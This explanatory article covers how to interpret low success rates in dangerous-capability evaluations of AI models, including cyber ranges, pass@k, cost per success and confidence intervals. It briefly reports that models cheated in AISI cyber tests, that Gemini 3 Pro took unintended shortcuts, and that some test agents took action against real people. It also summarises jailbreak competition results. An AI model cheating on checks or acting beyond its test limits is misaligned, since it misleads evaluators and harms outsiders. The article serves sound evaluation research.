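# Reporting low success rates in dangerous capability evaluations

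## What a success rate in these tests counts

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. AI developers, government institutes and a few specialist firms run these tests and publish the results as success rates (successes divided by trials). Developers use the rates to decide what protections a model needs, and governments use them to track how quickly the risks are changing. Many of the rates are low, and people misread low rates as showing either more or less danger than they do.

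In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body of the UK government, published a test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic. AISI had directed the model to attack The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. No model had completed it before.

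What may a reader conclude? That this model can carry out the attack, certainly: three complete takeovers settle that much. The figure of 30% is another matter. It describes ten runs on one network, with a fixed allowance of computing, no security team on the other side and a foothold in the network from the start. A company cannot read its own chance of a break-in off that number, and a minister should take no comfort from the seven failures. (The result has also aged. By December 2026 newer models were solving a harder range in every completed run.)

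### The kinds of test

The simplest tests are question sets, in which the evaluator gives the model a few dozen or a few hundred questions with known answers and counts the correct ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) (the report a developer publishes with a model, including safety test results) includes 322 virology questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Blind guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten, so even a low score can reflect real knowledge. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%.

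In autonomous attack tasks, the model works on a computer without human help. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) tests skills in isolation. The model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag", which makes success easy to check. A cyber range is a larger simulated network in which each break-in opens the way to the next. The Last Ones, a range that AISI describes as having about 20 machines in four subnetworks, requires dozens of steps in sequence. A run is one attempt at one task, and it ends when the model succeeds or reaches a set limit. Mythos Preview solved AISI's expert-level CTFs 73% of the time but finished The Last Ones only 30% of the time.

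Trials with people measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises two of them. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did laboratory work, and mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed the multi-stage task. Because writing a protocol and completing an experiment are different outcomes, the success rate for one does not estimate the success rate for the other.

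Developers test their own models and put the results in system cards. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems and publishes its work in blog posts and papers. In July 2026, it assessed the model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, its US counterpart. Developers also bring in outside specialists. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used the security lab Irregular for cyberattacks and the nonprofit SecureBio for biology.

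### From a score to a decision

A success rate has consequences when a developer compares it with a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger protections. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. No question set measures that directly, so OpenAI picks an "indicative threshold" for each test, often the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra met three of the four indicative thresholds, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, while acknowledging that laboratory trials with people might change the conclusion. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI set provisional pass marks on several new tests, drawing on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. All these cutoffs are informed guesses, so a score just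 below one is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability in question.

In cybersecurity, no single percentage determines whether a model reaches the Critical threshold. A model reaches it if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI judged that Astra can do this, based on benchmarks and supervised attempts to attack real software. In one attempt, Astra broke into a build of a widely used browser after 29 hours, then needed 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. This demonstration has no success rate, but it bears on the threshold more directly than most of the percentages do. The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The published rates were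 not enough to settle the question, so someone had to weigh these findings against each other.

### What goes under the fraction line

The same test can yield very different percentages, depending on what the evaluator counts as a trial. A striking case comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests. In one of its public competitions, people tried to talk AI models past their safeguards. The models gave way to 2.8% of the messages, yet about 26% of the participants got through at least once. Here are some of the units in use:

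| Test | Trials under the line | What counts as a success | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview | 10 runs | Taking over the whole network | 3 of 10 (30%) | AISI |
| The same ten runs | 32 steps | Each step completed, averaged over runs | 22 of 32 (69%) | AISI |
| FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra | 226 challenges | Solving the challenge | 86 of 226 (38%) | OpenAI |
| Public competition, 26 models | 5.7 million messages | A message that breaks the safeguards | 2.8% | Gray Swan |
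| The same competition | 4,508 people | At least one break | 1,179 of 4,508 (26%) | Gray Swan |

The two rows for The Last Ones come from the same ten runs. Counting steps gives partial credit for progress in failed runs, which a pass mark ignores. The three complete runs account for 96 steps, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18 steps each, more than the 16 that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged over all its runs. A network owner would want to know that the failed attacks got, on average, a little past halfway. But steps differ in difficulty, so completing 69% of them doesn't mean an attack is 69% of the way to a takeover.

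Benchmarks differ in whether they give partial credit. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in OpenAI's card, contains 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, and sets 16 milestones for each. The model gets five attempts per flaw, and milestones reached in any attempt count toward the score. A single attempt that ends in arbitrary code execution (running whatever code the attacker likes) earns full marks for that flaw. Astra scored 100%, but it could have done so while failing four of its five attempts at every flaw. ExploitGym, which has 869 challenges, gives no partial credit. An unfinished exploit that lets the attacker read and write memory at will would earn points on ExploitBench but count as a failure on ExploitGym.

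Evaluators also have to decide which successes are genuine and which runs to leave out. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a captured flag does not prove that the model carried out the intended attack. ExploitGym uses a second AI system to check for this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had completed 11 attacks on AISI's hardest range when an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Whether evaluators count that as 11 of 11 or 11 of 12 changes the success rate only slightly, but leaving out a lost run would make a large difference for a model with one success in three.

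#### One average, two models

Success rates averaged over several tasks are also ambiguous. Suppose an evaluator runs a model ten times on each of ten tasks, and ten of the hundred runs succeed. The success rate is then 10%.

A 10% success rate over ten attempts at each of ten tasks could mean that the model succeeds once on every task. An attacker who can afford repeated attempts will then probably get any of the ten done eventually. (The chance of at least one success in k attempts is called pass@k.) The same rate could also mean that the model succeeds every time on one task and never on the other nine. More attempts at those nine may be a waste of money, but anybody can rely on the model to do the tenth on the first try. Whether this is worse depends on the task, since reliable takeover of a network is alarming but reliable password guessing on a practice server is not.

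If a model's true chance of success were exactly 10% on every task, about a third of the tasks would still show no success in ten runs, because 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35. A model can therefore show no success on three or four tasks in a list even if it can do all of them.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, separate the two possibilities by measuring reach and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five or more independent runs, which excludes tasks solved only once by luck. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach. They found that, across model generations, reach improved on all six benchmarks they analysed, including cyber tasks, and reliability improved on five.

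Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra can be roughly split in the same way. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack tasks, Astra solved nine at least once and averaged 59%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved six and averaged 27%. If every task has equal weight, Astra succeeded in about 66% of its runs on the tasks it solved at least once, and Sol in about 45%. Astra therefore solved more tasks and was more reliable on those it could solve, which the rise in the average from 27% to 59% would not show by itself.

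### The conditions that belong to the number

**Elicitation** is the prompting, tools, budget and training that an evaluator uses to draw out a model's best performance. Capable models score low when elicitation is poor. AISI has pointed out that nobody can tell from a pass rate alone whether more engineering would help the model complete more tasks, and that bugs in the test can block a model that would otherwise succeed. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what Astra might do.

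**The token budget** may have the largest known effect of any setting in cyber tests. Models read and write text as tokens (fragments of words), and evaluators stop a run after a set number. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI had allowed Mythos Preview 100 million, and under a cap of 10 million its result would have been 0 of 10.

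In tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which is a little over five points per doubling and enough to cross a threshold. A low cap is still useful for comparing models over time, and AISI limits one of its task suites to 2.5 million tokens for this reason. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this cap understates what the models can do, so it is misleading to quote the capped figure as a ceiling.

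A success rate also depends on the **tools and feedback** an agent has. AISI used to give its test agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened that access after some agents took action against real people during a test. Results from before and after the change may not be comparable.

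Success rates can also depend on feedback, though this is less obvious. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. Someone attacking a server gets this feedback from the attempt itself, because the exploit either works or fails, while someone culturing a virus may wait days for it.

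An evaluator can disable a model's **safeguards** (refusals and misuse filters) to measure what the model is able to do, or leave them on to measure what an ordinary user could get out of it. The two results can differ widely, as OpenAI's card shows. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about hands-on knowledge in making biological weapons, well under the 80% threshold. But many of its errors were refusals, and when OpenAI counted each refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is between these scores, because the model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

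*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish both measurements. Its evidence comes from older models but makes the case well. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar scores, 70 to 75%, on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of a set of dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A low rate with safeguards on also lasts only as long as the safeguards do, so the rate without them matters even for a model that refuses nearly everything.

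**Defenders** are usually missing from these tests. AISI's ranges have lacked active security staff and defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Some evidence suggests that this makes attackers look more capable than they would be against a defended network. The AI systems in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) completed a fair share of realistic attack tasks, but they entered honeypots, which are decoys that reveal intruders, and left warning signs for defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes testing the effect directly by running the same attacking agents on the same networks with and without AI defenders.

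### Two ways to misread the result

One error is to take a low rate as proof of safety. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not show the model was unable to attack such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. AISI had therefore learned very little about the model's skill with industrial controls. It later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

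A success in a test does not prove danger in the world either. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the model's cyber safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error had given the model a head start. A single success needs at least as much qualification as these 12. The CSIS series sensibly calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Whether it does depends on who is using the model, what they already have and what obstacles remain.

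The 3 of 10 figure could be too low or too high. The token limit probably lowered it, since the model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens, and the absence of defenders probably raised it. Nobody has measured the two effects together on that network, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

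## Repeated attempts, pass@k and the cost of one success

A success rate describes a single run, but an attacker can usually try again. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* reports that a leading model solved a challenge about a misused cryptographic scheme in 1.7% of its runs, at $3.81 a run. The model evidently has the skill, although we would conclude that a person who failed that often lacked it.

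How much does running it again help? Call p the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that the attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever is left:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1.7%, each attempt fails with probability 0.983. Ten attempts give a 16% chance of at least one success, 41 give slightly better than even odds, and 175 give 95%. For small p, reaching even odds takes about 0.7/p attempts, and reaching 95% takes about 3/p.

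The formula assumes that p stays the same and that no attempt affects another. Both conditions hold when a model starts afresh each time against a target that never changes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that for each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, the chance of every attempt failing shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Real attacks would depart from these assumptions, because attackers can use what they learned from a failed run in the next one, which raises p, and a defender who notices the failure can fix the vulnerability, which reduces p to zero.

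### Estimating pass@k from a few runs

Nobody knows p exactly. An evaluator has a count, such as 3 successes in 10 runs, and the obvious move is to put 0.3 into the formula. For three attempts that gives 1 − 0.7^3, or 0.66. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this shortcut is biased and gave an estimator that is not:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

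Here n is the number of runs, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs on The Last Ones, so n = 10 and c = 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs and 35 ways to choose three of the seven failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 0.71.

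A smaller case shows the bias. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, so two attempts have a 75% chance of producing at least one success. If many evaluators make two runs each, a quarter of them see no success, half see one and a quarter see two. The shortcut gives these groups estimates of 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625 across all evaluators. Chen's estimator gives them 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75, the true value.

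For 3 successes in 10 runs, the correction changes the estimate by five points, which is small compared with the width of any confidence interval from ten runs. In practice, it matters more that the estimator can't be used when k exceeds the number of runs. Ten runs can support an estimate of pass@3 but not pass@30. When k equals n, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, depending on whether any run succeeded, so it can change sharply from one set of runs to the next. Chen and colleagues made 200 runs per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

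The choice of k also changes how large an improvement looks. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, doubling the single-attempt rate from 30% to 60%. The estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts rose from 71% to 97%. That looks like a smaller improvement, but the chance that all three attempts fail dropped from 29% to 3%.

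### Why an average cannot be extrapolated

All of this holds for a single task. Benchmarks usually report an average over many tasks, and putting that average into the formula gives badly wrong results when the tasks differ in difficulty.

Chen and colleagues print three programming problems that a version of Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average is 36%. Here is what repeated attempts would do to each problem, beside what one would predict from the average alone:

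| Attempts | Problem at 90% | Problem at 17% | Problem at 0.5% | True average | Predicted from the 36% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 17% | 0.5% | 36% | 36% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 84% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 39% | 80% | over 99.9% |

The prediction assumes a 36% success rate on each of the three problems, but none of them has that rate. Retrying adds almost nothing on the easy one, and the hard one needs 139 attempts to reach a 50% chance of one success. When tasks have different success rates, extrapolating from the average always overstates what retrying will achieve.

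Schaeffer and colleagues worked out the general shape of the true curve. Earlier researchers had found that when models make k attempts at each task in a set, the average success rate often follows a power law, −log(success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b), where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. This was puzzling because the failure rate on any single task falls exponentially with k, which is much faster.

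The explanation is the spread of single-attempt success rates across tasks. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging (1 − p)^k over them gives 1/(k + 1), so about 9% of the tasks remain unsolved after ten attempts. If every task had a rate of 50%, the average rate would be the same, but only about 0.1% of the tasks would remain unsolved. When the rates are evenly spread, each halving of the unsolved share requires roughly doubling the total number of attempts.

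More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the power law appears if and only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates follows a power law near zero. A small group of tasks with tiny success rates therefore determines how the average changes over many attempts. One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, had no such group. Attackers got past its safeguards on every harmful request within the allotted attempts, and their average success rate climbed faster than any power law.

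Hacking tasks seem to behave the same way as the mathematics problems and attempts to get past safeguards in their data. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws in open-source software. With one trial per flaw and a $2 spending limit, the model reproduced 28.9% of the flaws. If every flaw had a 28.9% chance of being reproduced in each trial, 30 trials would reproduce nearly all of them. With 30 trials and no spending limit, the model reproduced 66.7%. In the search for new flaws, one trial succeeded in 5% of cases, which would extrapolate to about 79% after 30 trials if every case had the same chance. Anthropic reports that 30 trials succeeded in just over 33% of projects.

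Retrying more than doubled one rate and multiplied the other by more than six, but a reader could not have worked out either result from the averages alone.

A reader who has the counts for each task could estimate pass@k more accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the distribution of single-attempt success rates, then compute pass@k from the curve. They treat the rate for a task with no successes as somewhere between 0 and 1/n, where n is the number of runs. On synthetic data, where they knew the true value of the exponent b, their method estimated it with about a tenth of the error of the usual method. Readers can't use this method if the evaluator publishes only the average success rate.

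### What developers count as solved

Developers use the word "solved" for quite different achievements, sometimes in the same document.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 trials. By that measure, Opus 4 solved 31 of 58 challenges, including 12 of 15 on web applications and 8 of 22 on cryptography. A challenge that the model can solve only 2.3% of the time has an even chance of being counted as solved, and the count does not distinguish it from one that the model can solve every time.

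In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic kept the 30 trials for its main set of challenges but switched to the average single-attempt rate for Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. By this measure, Opus 4.5 scored 0.82 and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.60. In its post for cyber defenders, Anthropic had given Sonnet 4.5's Cybench result as 76.5%, because it allowed ten attempts. Both figures for Sonnet 4.5 can be right (the selections of tasks may also have differed a little), but anyone who compared the new model's 0.82 with the old model's 76.5% would think that little had changed. Anthropic's later practice looks better. According to *Cybench*, a web summary of the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a single-attempt rate in that card and stated the number of trials next to it.

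Google has used a more generous count. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. Google made 5 to 30 attempts at each of the older hacking challenges. On a newer benchmark of "key skills", it made 30 to 50 attempts per challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10 to 30 with the other models. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the number ranged from 10 to 200, depending on the model and the difficulty of the challenge.

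The last column below gives the single-attempt rate at which a challenge would have an even chance of counting as solved.

| Result | Attempts allowed | Solved | Rate with an even chance of counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, all five categories | 30 | 31 of 58 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard key skills (Gemini 2.5 report) | 30 to 50 | 6 of 12 | 2.3% to 1.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, same hard key skills | 75 | 11 of 12 | 0.9% |

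Google raised the number of attempts to get a better signal on tasks where success is rare, and it acknowledges that its models are no longer strictly comparable. Extra attempts don't explain the rise from 6 to 11 solved challenges, because for the later report Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 attempts and Gemini 3 Pro only 75. But Gemini 3 Pro had longer runs and more tools. It found an unintended shortcut on two of its eleven challenges, and Google counted them after its experts judged that the model could probably have solved them without the shortcut.

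Counting any success makes sense for a developer who wants to rule a capability out. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole attack, which is stronger evidence after many attempts than it would be after one. But the same count is a poor measure of reliability. Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below its threshold for autonomous attacks partly because the model "cannot consistently complete" about half of the medium and hard challenges. In fact, the model failed every attempt at the challenges that Google didn't count as solved, and it may have solved a counted challenge only once in fifty tries.

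### The price of one success

Knowing that 41 attempts give even odds of at least one success is of limited use without knowing whether anyone can afford that many. Irregular therefore also proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
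|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and using a published flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The task with the higher success rate costs four times as much, so ranking the two tasks by rate and by price gives opposite orders. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the chance of success is small but the price is manageable. Many criminals can find a few hundred dollars. Evaluators can also use price to compare models in ways that success rates don't allow. An older, cheaper model may produce more successes per dollar than the newest one, and a model that cuts the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $1,000 changes the risk even if it succeeds no more often than its predecessor.

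I'm inclined to agree with this as far as it goes, but the two dollar figures are less certain than they look.

 

These costs are averages. About half of those who tried the first challenge would succeed by the 41st attempt, after spending roughly $156. About 36% would still not have succeeded after spending the average of $224, nor would one in twenty after spending $667.

The limit on each run also affects the cost per success. Successful runs cost less because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs continue to the limit, which Irregular set at 100 steps for the first challenge and 1,000 for the second. In the second challenge, a successful run cost $7.15, while the average run cost $40.18. If an attacker stopped every run at $10 and lost no successes, each success would cost about $240 instead of $965. Irregular warns that results under a fixed limit reflect both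 the model's ability and an arbitrary cutoff.

Irregular's table doesn't give the number of successes behind each figure, but its 4.16% success rate is consistent with one success in 24 runs. If there was only one, a second success would have halved the cost per success, and with none there would have been no cost to report.

Irregular treats a task with no successes as a likely limit of the model's ability. It also asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, since failure after spending $10,000 differs from failure after spending $2. This request is sounder than the inference about ability, because a model with a true success rate of 1% would still have a 37% chance of no success in 100 runs.

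Irregular names several other limits. A skilled group with its own tools may pay less than the evaluator did, and a beginner who can't reproduce the evaluator's setup will pay more. Prices fall, so a dollar figure needs a date, and a token count would help later readers update it. Defenders on live systems would also raise the cost. Even so, a rough estimate is better than none, and few developers have given one. Irregular mentions two exceptions. Anthropic published the cost per trial on CyberGym for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI published the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges for GPT-5.2.

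### When an attacker can keep trying

Cheap attempts help only attackers who can use them. Irregular has in mind criminals who attack many poorly defended systems and don't much care which ones they get into.

**Many targets.** Suppose such a criminal makes one run against each of 1,000 systems, and the average chance of success is 1.7%. The expected result is 17 break-ins for about $3,810. This is true whether every system has a 1.7% chance of being broken into, or 17 systems are certain to be broken into and the rest are impossible to break into. A second pass over the remaining systems would yield nearly 17 more break-ins on average in the first case, and none in the second.

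A failed cyberattack can leave the target unchanged and the vulnerability still open. It is also often hard to attribute, and defenders have to pick it out from a lot of harmless traffic. How far this holds depends on the target. In its system cards, Anthropic describes attacks on web applications as more forgiving of failure, so a model with a moderate success rate could already be a real help. For its challenges on breaking into remote servers, it says that real systems resist repeated intrusion attempts and that meaningful help likely requires consistent success. For network attacks, it adds that a high success rate over many attempts may be of little direct use to novices, who need the model to do everything.

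**A way to recognise success.** This condition is easy to overlook because pass@k takes it for granted. Chen and colleagues point out that the measure is equivalent to having an all-knowing judge pick the best of k attempts. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of their programming problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and tests that could identify a working program. When the researchers instead chose one of the 100 attempts using the probability the model had assigned to each, it solved 44.5%, so most of the benefit of retrying was lost.

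In hacking, checking whether an attempt worked often takes no extra effort. Where no quick check exists, a person has to examine the attempts one by one, so the price of a run is a poor guide to the price of a success.

Detection can upset the whole calculation. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out for good. Every attempt ends in success (probability p), in exclusion (probability (1 − p) × d) or in another try. The chance of ever succeeding is therefore

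p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

An attacker who faces no risk of detection and keeps trying will eventually succeed. If p is 1.7%, a 1% chance of detection per failure lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught to 63%, and a 10% chance lowers it to 15%. An attacker with a single-attempt success rate of 30% would still succeed 81% of the time at the same 10% detection rate. So when a target is closely monitored, raising p helps the attacker far more than making attempts cheaper.

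Irregular accepts this for skilled groups, often working for a state, that pursue one particular system. Being caught may close off their route and bring legal or political trouble. They need to be nearly certain of success within a few attempts. Some operations require every attempt to succeed, for example when an intruder must pass through several machines in turn without setting off an alarm. The chance of k successes in a row is p^k. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time gets through ten steps only 35% of the time, and one that succeeds 30% of the time gets through three in a row less than 3% of the time.

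### Low rates that found real flaws

Searching for flaws in published software meets all three conditions unusually well. There are thousands of programs to search, the searcher works on a private copy that nobody defends, and for some kinds of flaw a machine can check the result.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. The model receives a short description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input passes an automatic check if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest success rate on the full set, at 17.9%. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300, compared with 7.7% when the researchers allowed it only minimal reasoning.

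A full evaluation cost roughly $3,000, or about $2 per flaw attempted. With a 17.9% success rate, each flaw reproduced cost around $11. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

Some runs that the success rate counted as failures still found real flaws. In 759 cases, a model produced an input that crashed the repaired version as well, which made the run unsuccessful. The researchers tried these inputs on the latest versions of the programs, and 35 still caused crashes. After removing duplicates, they were left with nine flaws that nobody had reported before, which had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days.

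Wang and colleagues then dropped the descriptions and let two models search the current versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1, which had a success rate of only 3.5% on the benchmark without a description, caused 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 7 previously unknown flaws. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes and found 22 previously unknown flaws, about one for every 20 projects. Four flaws turned up in both searches, so the two models found 25 different flaws, bringing the total to 34 with the earlier nine.

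Retrying with a different model or set of tools also helped. With GPT-4.1, four sets of tools had similar success rates, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly double the rate of the best set alone. At least one model succeeded on 27.2% of the flaws. Attackers can combine models and tools, so the best single score understates what they can do.

These findings are limited because an input that crashes a program shows that a flaw exists, but CyberGym does not test whether a model can turn that input into a break-in. The automatic check also works mainly for memory errors in programs written in C and C++. The same searches help defenders, and the researchers reported every unknown flaw to the software's maintainers. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor with 920 flaws, also tests whether a model can repair what it finds.

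*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes a smaller test without an automatic check. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, had found a flaw by hand in a file-sharing component of the Linux kernel. He gave the relevant code to OpenAI's o3 model 100 times, with no tools, to see whether it would find the flaw too. It did so in 8 runs. He counted 66 runs in which it reported no flaw and 28 false alarms (the three figures add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly off). Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs of 100, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

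At a success rate of 8%, nine attempts give better than even odds of at least one success. Heelan then made the task harder by supplying nearly four times as much code, and o3 found the known flaw in 1 run of 100. Although that result would usually be read as near failure, Heelan found among the other reports from those runs a second real flaw, similar to the first, that he had not known about. It has since been fixed in the kernel.

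Heelan gives no dollar costs, and they would leave out the main burden, which was reading the reports. He had to read them because no program sorted the true ones from the false, and he puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. Some of o3's reports on the original flaw showed that his proposed fix was insufficient. He noticed this only when he reread them later, and doubts he would have read every report closely enough to catch it the first time.

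## What zero or a handful of successes can show

The three models Heelan tested found the kernel flaw in 8, 3 and 0 of 100 runs. This suggests a ranking, but only tentatively, because a second set of 100 runs would give somewhat different counts. Luck matters far more in ten runs, which is all many evaluators have the budget for.

A confidence interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with an observed result. To find it for 3 successes in 10 runs, suppose first that the model's true rate is only 6.7%. Three or more successes would then turn up in 2.5% of all sets of ten runs. Now suppose the true rate is 65%. Three or fewer successes would turn up in 2.5% of sets. Rates beyond these two limits would make the result more surprising still, so the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. (The 95% describes the method: intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95%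 of the time.)

| Result | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Newer version, same range | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| o3 on Heelan's kernel flaw | 8 of 100 | 8% | 3.5% to 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, same flaw | 3 of 100 | 3% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| o3 with nearly four times as much code | 1 of 100 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |

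The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap heavily. If both had a true success rate of 45%, they would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these twenty runs are too few to show it.

Any figure computed from the success rate is just as uncertain as the rate. For the April result, the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts was 71%, with an interval of 19% to 96%. If Irregular's expected cost of $965 per success rests on one success in 24 runs, those runs are compatible with an expected cost from about $190 to $38,000.

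Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). It fails for small counts. With 1 success in 10 runs, its lower limit is −9%. With no successes in 10 runs, the square root is zero, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies certainty that the model will never succeed. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper for emergency doctors, warns that the common approximate methods do not work for a study with no adverse events.

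### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails all n of its runs. As in the formula for pass@k, the chance of that at a true success rate of p is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely the result, so the largest rate still compatible with it at the 5% level solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs this gives 26%. When p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. The approximation is a little high for ten runs, at 30%, but by 100 runs both figures are about 3%.

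James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations. No patient in any series had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. Eypasch and colleagues considered it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

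Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to find Heelan's flaw in 100 attempts, so the upper bound on its success rate is 3%, the same rate he observed for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The bound can vary more among challenges listed as unsolved. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge in its Gemini 3 Pro report, so the true success rate on an unsolved challenge could be up to 26% after 10 attempts or up to 1.5% after 200.

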